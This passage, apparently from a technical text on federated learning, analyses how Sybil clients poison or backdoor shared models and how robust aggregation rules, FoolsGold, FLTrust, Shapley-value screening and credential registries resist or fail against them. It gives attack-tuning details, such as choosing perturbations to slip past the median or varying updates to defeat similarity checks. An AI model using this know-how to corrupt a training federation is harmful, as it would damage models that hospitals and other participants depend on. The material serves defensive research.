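So far we have assumed that honest clients agree with one another. In the earlier federation, where each client held one digit, the client with the 1s proposed raising a pixel's weight by 0.72 and the other nine proposed lowering it by 0.04, so the correct average was 0.036. Suppose one Sybil joins and also proposes −0.04.

The aggregator now receives ten updates that agree and one that differs. If the one that differs came from the attacker, the ten honest clients would be unanimous, and any sensible rule would return −0.04. The aggregator can't distinguish that case from this one, so it must return −0.04 here too, which moves the model the wrong way. The attacker controls only one client in eleven, but that is enough to create a tie because it only has to match the number of honest clients whose data includes 1s.

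Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turn this into a general limit. Let $L_i(w)$ be the loss of model $w$ on client $i$'s data and $L_H(w)$ the average loss of the honest clients. Their data satisfy $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity if, for every $w$,

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_H(w)\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla L_H(w)\|^2 .$$

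The left-hand side measures how far the honest gradients scatter around their average. $G$ limits the scatter that remains at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero. $B$ limits how fast the scatter can grow as the average gradient gets longer.

Allouah and colleagues prove that if $G$ is above zero, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error on all problems of this kind unless

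$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} .$$

This is the breakdown point. It is the usual one half when $B$ is 0, but falls to a third when $B$ is 1, a sixth when $B$ is 2 and an eleventh when $B$ is 3.

A small regression problem from the same paper gives an example of $B = 1$. One client has the gradient $w$ and the other has the gradient 0, because its only data point carries no information about the parameter. The average gradient is $w/2$ and the variance is $w^2/4$, the square of the average. Honest clients can therefore reach $B = 1$ even when their data don't conflict.

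Below the breakdown point, the extra loss of the final model can still be at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2 ,$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the average honest loss. With 100 clients and $B=1$, the middle factor is 0.14 for 10 malicious clients, 3 for 30 and 33 for 33.

The proof uses three groups of clients. One group of $f$ strongly prefers one model, another group of $f$ strongly prefers a second model, and the remaining $n-2f$ mildly prefer the second. Either strong group could be the attackers. Suppose there are ten clients and $f=3$. Three prefer a parameter value of 1, three prefer 0, and the other four also prefer 0, but only a hundredth as strongly. If the clients that prefer 1 are honest, the best value for the honest clients is 3/3.04, or about 0.99. If they are malicious, it is 0. Seven of the ten clients are honest in both cases, but the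 preferences of four of them are too weak to determine which value is right.

As a rough calculation for the federation with one digit per client, suppose the ten honest gradients have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Their average has a squared length of 0.1 and their variance is 0.9, so if $G$ is small, $B^2$ must be about 9. The limit is then one eleventh, which a single Sybil among eleven clients already reaches. A larger $G$ would allow a smaller $B$ but would increase the unavoidable error.

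This example is even further from meeting the conditions of Krum's own proof. The proof assumes that honest clients draw their data from one distribution. With two attackers among twelve clients, it also requires the average gradient to be more than six times as long as a typical honest client's deviation from that average. Here the average is only a third as long as the deviation.

The breakdown point describes the worst case, so particular attacks may fail even when the share of attackers is well above it. Allouah and colleagues trained a regression model with seven honest clients, each holding a single data point, and three attackers. A robust form of gradient descent, which mixed each update with its nearest neighbours and then took a trimmed mean, succeeded against four well-known attacks.

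### A limit on clients and a limit on a class

For plain averaging, the relevant threshold was the attacker's influence on the target class. The conditions in this section instead depend on how many clients in the whole federation are malicious, whatever data they hold. A robust rule can be much safer or much more fragile than averaging, depending on how the data are spread.

With plain averaging, 101 Sybils dedicated to one class were enough to outweigh the 1,000 honest clients that each held the same mix of ten classes. With the median instead, the result is the 551st of the 1,101 values. If all the Sybils propose values below those of the honest clients, the result moves from about the 500th of the 1,000 honest values to the 450th. To take full control of a parameter, the attacker would need more than 1,000 Sybils.

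When each client holds examples of only one digit, a model trained by averaging client updates learns every digit and withstands an attack until the Sybils outnumber the honest client that holds the target class. A model trained with the median instead fails to learn the digits even without an attack. An operator who switches from averaging to the median therefore assumes that honest clients resemble one another, and in federated learning they often don't.

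### Zero to nine Sybils

Fung and colleagues tested the rules in this difficult setting in their 2020 experiments. They added zero to nine Sybils to the ten honest clients, who held one digit each, and tried both the 1-to-7 label flip and the white-pixel backdoor. They told Multi-Krum the exact number of Sybils, which no real operator would know, and ran the trimmed mean with $\beta$ at 10% and 20%. They measured the share of targeted test images that the model classified as 7s, averaged over five runs.

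| Rule | Result as the Sybils increased, for both attacks |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Attack rate rose sharply once there was more than one Sybil |
| Multi-Krum | Performed especially poorly and removed honest clients |
| Median | Inadequate against larger numbers of Sybils |
| Trimmed mean | Inadequate against larger numbers of Sybils |

The Sybils never made up more than 47% of the clients, even when there were nine of them, so the median should have been safe by client count alone. Its guarantee failed because the honest clients' data differed so much.

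Multi-Krum removes honest clients because near-identical Sybils lower one another's scores, as in the earlier example with two Sybils, and each extra Sybil strengthens the effect. When the rule is given the number of Sybils, each score covers eight neighbours, however many Sybils there are. With nine Sybils, all eight of a Sybil's neighbours are copies, so its score is close to zero. The rule then removes the nine clients with the highest scores, all of which are honest.

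Knowing $f$ tells the aggregator how many updates to discard but not which ones. If the Sybils' updates are nearly identical and the honest ones lie equally far apart, Multi-Krum removes one honest client for every Sybil. It always averages ten updates, so it gives the Sybils more weight than plain averaging would:

| Sybils | Their share under plain averaging | Their share under Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|
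| 2 | 17% | 20% |
| 5 | 33% | 50% |
| 9 | 47% | 90% |

These shares come from an idealised calculation, and random training batches would make real updates less regular.

The trimmed mean can fail with a single Sybil. If a pixel has brightness 1 in every image, then in the first training step of the simple digit classifier, each client proposes +0.9 for the weight linking that pixel to the class it holds, and −0.1 for the weight linking it to every other class. With one Sybil among eleven clients and $\beta$ at 10%, the rule drops the highest and lowest proposals for each weight. For class 7, the Sybil and the honest holder of 7s both propose +0.9, so one of these values survives the trimming and the average is about +0.01. Every other class has only one proposal of +0.9, which the rule removes, leaving an average of −0.1. This pushes the model towards predicting 7 for every image, although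 one Sybil in eleven clients is within the 10% that the rule is meant to tolerate.

Under the median, the same pixel's weight falls by 0.1 for every class until there are eight Sybils. With nine Sybils, ten of the 19 clients propose +0.9 for class 7, so the weight for class 7 rises and the others fall. A low attack rate with few Sybils would therefore not show that the median protected the model, because a model that has learned nothing might also classify few 1s as 7s.

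The median leaves the corner pixel's weights unchanged, because the ten honest clients propose no change to them and outnumber the nine Sybils. But the Sybils' images are ordinary digits apart from the white pixel, so they also push the rest of the model towards 7. If the model ends up classifying every image as a 7, the Sybils don't need the trigger.

A second experiment by Fung and colleagues suggests that Multi-Krum works better when clients hold similar data. They gave ten honest clients a uniform mixture of digits and added five Sybils that tried to keep the training from finishing. Multi-Krum stopped the attack when $f$ was larger than the number of Sybils, but failed when $f$ was set too low, at 2. The two experiments used different attacks, so the comparison is imperfect.

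### Attackers inside the honest range

Other defences mostly rest on the same two assumptions. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) benchmarked 17 defences against 15 attacks on two datasets, with uniform and uneven data. They list ten of the 17 as designed only for IID data, including all four rules described here. They give 16 of the 17 a limit of one half or less on the share of malicious clients. The exception, FLTrust, relies on a small clean dataset held by the server. The 16 include FoolsGold, although Fung and colleagues designed it to work without such a limit.

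Of the attacks in which clients manipulate their updates directly, three did best on MNIST. One of these, A Little Is Enough, shows how the attacker's share and the differences between honest clients work together. The attacker calculates the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter, and all its clients propose a value $z$ standard deviations from the mean. It chooses $z$ so that enough honest clients happen to lie even further out on the same side. Those clients and the malicious ones together form a majority, and the median lands on the attacker's value or beyond it. If the honest values follow a normal distribution with cumulative distribution function $\Phi$, the largest workable $z$ is given by

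$$\Phi(z) = \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n-f} .$$

If 10 of 50 clients are malicious, the attacker needs 16 honest clients beyond its value to form a majority of 26, and $z$ is about 0.25. If 20 are malicious, it needs only six, and $z$ rises to about 0.84, so doubling the attacker's share here more than triples the shift. The shift is also proportional to the standard deviation, so if honest clients' updates vary twice as much, the same number of malicious clients can move the model twice as far.

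## What can replace an honest majority?

If Sybils can outnumber the honest clients, an aggregator that sees only updates has no basis for favouring the larger group and needs another way to identify trustworthy clients. FoolsGold relies on Sybils resembling one another more than honest clients do, FLTrust on a small set of clean data at the server, and credentials on an authority that knows which clients are genuine. Each defence fails against an attacker who can make its assumption false.

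### Similarity

In each round of FoolsGold, the aggregator does the following:

1. It adds up all of client $i$'s updates so far into a history, $H_i = \sum_t \Delta_{i,t}$. Random training batches make any single update noisy, but much of the noise cancels in the sum.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ of every pair of histories and notes each client's highest similarity to anyone else, $v_i = \max_{j \ne i} c_{ij}$.
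3. It "pardons" clients that are less suspicious than the ones they resemble. If $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$.
4. It gives client $i$ the weight $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \ne i} c_{ij}$, then divides all the weights by the largest one, so that at least one client has a weight of 1.
5. It pushes the weights towards 0 or 1 with a logit function, replacing $\alpha_i$ by

$$\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

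and cutting off anything below 0 or above 1. The constant $\kappa$ controls how sharply the weights separate, and Fung and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments.

6. It multiplies each client's latest update by the client's weight and adds the results to the model.

Suppose two Sybils have the histories (1, 0.1) and (1, 0), and one honest client has the history (0, 1).

| Client | History | Highest similarity | After pardoning | Weight | Rescaled weight | Final weight |
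|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil | (1, 0.1) | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Sybil | (1, 0) | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Honest | (0, 1) | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 1 | 1 |

The honest client slightly resembles the first Sybil, but that Sybil resembles another client much more closely, so pardoning divides the honest client's similarity by ten. The logit function gives about −4.8 for the Sybils, which the aggregator raises to 0, so the model moves only in the direction of the honest client's update.

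The logit step matters because the Sybils' weights, though already close to zero, can add up. Together, 990 Sybils with a weight of 0.005 each would have almost five times the weight of one honest client. When Fung and colleagues set 990 Sybils against ten honest clients, FoolsGold stopped the attack and kept the model accurate, but the attack succeeded when they removed the logit step.

They tested the other parts in the same way. Removing the history let through an attack by five Sybils that trained on one image at a time, which made each update very noisy. Removing the pardoning step did not help the attackers in a test on network traffic, but it made the model less accurate on the targeted classes because the aggregator penalised honest clients that resembled Sybils. Without pardoning, for example, an honest client with a similarity of 0.7 to a Sybil would have a weight of 0.3, which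 the logit step turns into 0. If the Sybils have a similarity of 0.99 to one another, pardoning reduces the honest client's similarity to 0.49, and its final weight is about 0.52 if the largest weight was already 1.

Larger groups of Sybils are easier for FoolsGold to detect. It also held up when Fung and colleagues varied the attack in ways that kept the Sybils training on data:

- With five Sybils, they tried every combination of true digit and false label on MNIST. The highest attack success rate was 2%.
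- Sybils that mixed between 20% and 80% poisoned data with correctly labelled data did no better than 0.3%.
- When they varied how much the clients' data overlapped, from one class per client to a uniform mixture, the highest rate was about 1%.
- The worst result in a test of different batch sizes was 4.8%, on product reviews with a batch of one.

These Sybils had a common goal and pursued it by ordinary training, so their updates were bound to be similar. Fung and colleagues also prove that FoolsGold eventually ignores the Sybils and trains only on the honest clients' data. The proof assumes that every Sybil is training toward the same model and that honest clients' similarity to one another stays below a limit, which is about 0.38 when $\kappa$ is 1. The attacker can choose to violate the first assumption, and the second may not hold for the honest clients' data.

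### Attackers that do not look alike

A single attacker has no accomplices sending similar updates. In one test of FoolsGold with a single backdoor attacker, the backdoor failed, but FoolsGold also suppressed honest updates. The model became poor at recognising 7s, which brought overall accuracy below 80%.

Fung and colleagues suggest combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum. They tested this against five Sybils flipping labels and a lone attacker attempting model replacement at the same time. Each defence failed on its own, but together they stopped both attacks. However, the defender had to know that there was one attacker for Multi-Krum to remove. The combination therefore brings back a limit on the number of malicious clients, but only for those that don't resemble one another. An attacker who can make several Sybils look unrelated could exceed this limit.

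Coordinated Sybils can avoid looking alike by disguising their updates or by attacking only when their updates differ enough. Either way, some of what they do doesn't advance the attack. Using a pair of Sybils that combined both methods on MNIST, Fung and colleagues estimated that at one setting an attacker would need at least ten Sybils for every honest client that holds the target class. Against plain averaging, the attacker only has to outnumber those clients. The attacker also has to find a suitable setting largely by guesswork.

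If the same ratio held in the earlier federation of 1,000 honest clients with ten balanced classes, the attacker would need about 1,000 dedicated Sybils instead of 101. At $25 a phone, FoolsGold would raise the price of the attack from about $2,500 to $25,000, which the attacker may still be able to afford. The increase would hardly matter in a federation that lets anyone register emulated phones.

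### Redundancy

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FedLAD*, look for redundant client models rather than similar ones. The server treats each client's model as a row of numbers and uses Gaussian elimination, the standard method of solving simultaneous equations, to find a set of models in which none is a weighted sum of the others. It averages those models equally and discards the rest. Xiong and colleagues argue that this loses no information, because the discarded models are weighted sums of the ones kept.

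But a redundant model is not necessarily malicious. Suppose three clients send (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Each is the sum or difference of the other two, so the server could discard any one of them as redundant. The algebra doesn't show which client is malicious, and the average of the remaining two models depends on which one the server discards. It is (0.5, 0.5) without the third model and (0.5, 1) without the first.

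Real models are also unlikely to be redundant in this sense. In the experiments, ten clients trained neural networks with far more than ten parameters, and randomly chosen batches alone should keep any model from being an exact weighted sum of the others. The method would then discard identical copies but keep nearly every other model, much like plain averaging. Xiong and colleagues don't report how many models it discarded.

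The FedLAD paper tested the defence against clients that swapped two labels in their own data, using two photograph collections (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and one collection of news articles. Between 20% and 80% of the ten clients were malicious. According to the abstract, the attack success rate stayed low throughout this range, but the detailed results show that it rose sharply once more than 50% of clients were malicious on CIFAR-10 and the news articles, and once more than 70% were on CIFAR-100. FedLAD still did better than the five defences it was compared with, which included the median and Krum.

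Xiong and colleagues attribute the sharp rise to there being too few honest models left to cancel out the malicious ones. If so, malicious models were getting into the average, and the defence still depended on honest clients outweighing them. None of the attackers adapted to the defence. An adaptive attacker would only need to avoid sending redundant models, and ordinary training probably avoids that already.

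### Trusted data

A server with clean data of its own can check updates without comparing clients with one another. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2021) proposed FLTrust on this basis. In each round, the server trains the current model on its small dataset and obtains an update of its own, $\Delta_0$. It then scores each client by how closely the client's update points in the same direction:

$$\tau_k = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\bigr).$$

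An update that points away from the server's gets a score of zero. The server shrinks or stretches all the updates to the length of its own and averages them in proportion to their scores:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{\sum_k \tau_k} \sum_k \tau_k\, \frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\,\Delta_k .$$

FLTrust can tolerate a malicious majority because a client's score doesn't depend on what the others send, so Sybils can't make an honest client look like an outlier by outnumbering it. Rescaling also stops a client from gaining influence by sending a huge update.

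Its success depends on what the dataset contains. Consider the federation with one digit per client at the start of training, when the simple digit classifier gives every digit a probability of 0.1. Suppose that the average images of the ten digits are vectors of equal length and that any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The cosine between each client's update and the server's is then:

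| Client | Server has all ten digits equally | Server has every digit except 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest client with 1s | 0.22 | −0.22 |
| Honest client with another digit | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Sybil with 1s labelled 7 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

When the server's dataset covers every class, the ten honest clients get equal weight and the Sybils get none, however many there are. If the dataset has no 1s, the server's own training only lowers the score for class 1. The server then rejects the honest client that has 1s, because its update raises that score, and accepts the Sybils' updates, which lower it.

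Each Sybil has only a tenth of the weight of an accepted honest client, but 990 Sybils would together have as much weight as 99 such clients, and only nine honest clients remain. An honest client with examples of the class does not help if the server's data has none.

Even with complete data, the Sybils' cosine is only slightly below zero, and a small, unrepresentative set of images could push it above zero. The calculation also covers only the first training step and assumes the Sybils train normally. An attacker who combined honest training with a little poison could deliberately get a positive score.

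Representative data may also be hard to obtain without giving up some privacy, as Tertulino and colleagues point out for clinical records.

### Judging updates by accuracy

A server could also use its data to test whether an update improves the model. Reject on Negative Influence (RONI), a defence originally designed to screen training data, works this way. Fung and colleagues adapted it to federated learning and gave the server 10,000 test images, divided equally among the ten digits. Ten honest clients held one digit each, and five Sybils labelled 1s as 7s.

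The server gave negative scores to all five Sybils, but also to nine of the ten honest clients. An update from a client with only 3s makes the model worse at other digits, so the server scores it as harmful. Only the client with 1s got a positive score, probably because its updates repaired the Sybils' damage. Most honest updates looked harmful on their own because no single honest client's data was representative, even though the server's was.

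Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut (2025), in *FedSV*, try to avoid this problem by judging clients in combination. They use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a group. Imagine adding the clients to the model one at a time, in every possible order. A client's Shapley value is the average change in accuracy when it joins:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi} \bigl[\, v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \,\bigr],$$

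where $N$ is the number of clients, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the group that joins before client $i$ in the order $\pi$, and $v$ is the accuracy of a group's combined model.

For example, suppose the untrained model has 10% accuracy. A malicious client leaves it at 10% if it joins first, lowers it from 60% to 40% if it joins second, and lowers it from 80% to 65% if it joins third. Each position is equally likely, so the malicious client's Shapley value is the average of 0, −20 and −15, or about −11.7 percentage points. The two honest clients would each have a value of about 33.3 points.

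The server sorts the clients into two clusters by their average scores and uses only the cluster with higher scores. If the scores don't differ enough to justify two clusters, it keeps all the clients. This method doesn't require knowing how many clients are malicious. Twenty clients can form more than a million different groups, so the server estimates the scores from a sample of the orders in which clients can be added to a group.

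To measure accuracy, the server needs trusted labelled examples from every class. If the clients measure it instead, Sybils can lie about the results. Accuracy can also miss a targeted attack on a rare class, because the error in an estimated Shapley value could easily hide the small drop in accuracy.

Otmani and colleagues tested FedSV on MNIST with 20 clients, of which between four and ten were malicious. The attackers never had more than half of the clients, so the tests can't show that FedSV withstands a malicious majority. The threat model assumes that attackers can coordinate and know the aggregation rule and, in the extreme case, the data and models of some of the other clients. This makes the defence more credible only to the extent that the attacks used to test it rely on that knowledge.

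### Identity

A federation can check who sends updates instead of judging their content. Tertulino and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated federation of ten hospitals. They divided records of 546,028 hospital admissions, 2.16% of which ended in death, among the hospitals. They then trained a small neural network to predict which patients had died, using seven variables such as age and the number of diagnoses.

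One hospital had a death rate of 0.11% and another had 10.5%, and the largest had about twelve times as many admissions as the smallest. But every hospital had at least 50 deaths, so each had examples of both outcomes.

To join the federation, a hospital shows its licence to an issuer, such as a health ministry or licensing board. The issuer signs a digital credential, which can expire and which the issuer can revoke. In each round, the hospital sends its update to the aggregator and records a short digital fingerprint of the update in a registry on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The registry accepts fingerprints only from hospitals with a valid credential, and the aggregator uses only updates that match an accepted fingerprint.

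Tertulino and colleagues tested three kinds of Sybil over 50 rounds of training. In the first kind, every Sybil sent the same random numbers. In the second, those numbers varied from one Sybil to another. In the third, the Sybils trained normally on real records with every label reversed. Between two and 15 Sybils joined in the tenth round, and 15 made up 60% of the participants. The researchers gave the median, the trimmed mean and Krum the true number of Sybils, as far as the formulas allowed.

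The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Without an attack, the model reached about 0.87 with plain averaging and 0.89 with the median or FoolsGold. The table shows results with ten Sybils, half of all participants, unless otherwise noted.

| Defence | Identical Sybils | Varied Sybils | Reversed labels |
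|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.568 with only five Sybils | Not reported | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.500 | 0.792 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | Below 0.5 | 0.790 | 0.191 |
| Krum | Below 0.5 | 0.897 | 0.113 |
| Norm bounding | 0.880 | Not reported | 0.202 |
| FoolsGold | 0.888 | 0.464 with only five Sybils | 0.892 |
| Credentials, plain averaging | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

The median, trimmed mean and Krum worked while Sybils were in the minority and failed when half the participants sent the same update. Norm bounding here used the median length of the round's updates as its limit. It withstood ten identical Sybils only because the researchers took the shorter of the two middle lengths as the median, and that length came from an honest hospital. With 15 Sybils, the limit came from a Sybil and the AUC fell to 0.435.

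FoolsGold was the only defence based on the content of updates that withstood identical Sybils at every share of participants, with an AUC of 0.888 even when they made up 60%. It also stopped the Sybils with reversed labels, whose common goal made their updates similar.

Sybils that varied their updates defeated FoolsGold. The variation reduced their expected similarity to one another from 1 to 0.5, while the honest hospitals' updates were more alike because they reflected the same medical patterns. If the honest hospitals had a similarity of 0.9, FoolsGold would first give them a weight of 0.1 and the Sybils a weight of 0.5. Rescaling would turn these weights into 0.2 and 1, and the logit step would turn them into 0 and 1. In the measured results with five Sybils, their share of the total weight rose from about a third in the tenth round to all of it by the 26th.

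This is strong evidence against relying on similarity alone, with two reservations. The varied Sybils sent random numbers to wreck the model, while Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold to defend against targeted attacks. Tertulino and colleagues also left out FoolsGold's optional filter, which compares only the most influential parameters, so a complete version might have done better.

No single amount of variation among the Sybils defeated every rule. Krum failed when the Sybils were identical and FoolsGold failed when they varied most, but each withstood the attack that defeated the other. With an intermediate amount of variation, both withstood the attack while the median still failed. An attacker who knows which defence the server uses can choose the amount of variation that defeats it.

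### What credentials leave open

The credential check doesn't depend on what Sybils send. The registry rejected all 15,785 fingerprints that Sybils submitted during training, so the model was unharmed even when Sybils made up 60% of participants. The experiments mainly confirm that the software enforces the rule and don't test whether an attacker could deceive the issuer.

Credentials also don't stop a genuine hospital from cheating. Tertulino and colleagues had the largest hospitals reverse the labels in their own data, with no Sybils present.

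| Cheating hospitals | Credentials, plain averaging | Credentials, median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.746 | 0.894 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.411 | 0.893 |

Results under plain averaging varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. With one cheating hospital, the three runs ended at 0.886, 0.874 and 0.480. The largest hospitals did so much damage partly because federated averaging gives them the most weight.

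With the median, the model performed as well as it would have without an attack. Its accuracy was the same with five, ten or 15 Sybils because the credential check removed them before the server calculated the median. Credentials make an honest majority a reasonable assumption again by tying each client to an institution, and the median can then handle a dishonest minority. Among ten hospitals, it could in principle tolerate up to four dishonest ones.

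The median's success also depended on the data. Every simulated hospital had both deaths and survivors, so no honest hospital was the only one with examples of a class. If only one hospital treated a rare disease, the median could discard its contribution, as it did in the federation with one digit per client. Tertulino and colleagues did not test targeted attacks, larger groups of colluding hospitals or hospitals that lied about how much data they had. They also created all ten hospitals by splitting one hospital system's records, so the hospitals' data are probably more alike than those of independent institutions.

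The checks added little time or expense. On a local test system, recording a fingerprint took about 1% as long as a hospital's training. The researchers estimated fees of about $28 for a round with ten hospitals on the main Ethereum blockchain, or about $0.14 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

If the hospitals trust the server's operator, the server can exclude Sybils just as well without a blockchain, by checking ordinary digital certificates. The registry lets the hospitals verify which updates the server was allowed to use, but proving that it used them correctly would take further safeguards. With either system, a careless or corrupt issuer could give credentials to hospitals that don't exist. The registry would show who had approved the fake hospitals, but they would count as honest members until somebody noticed.
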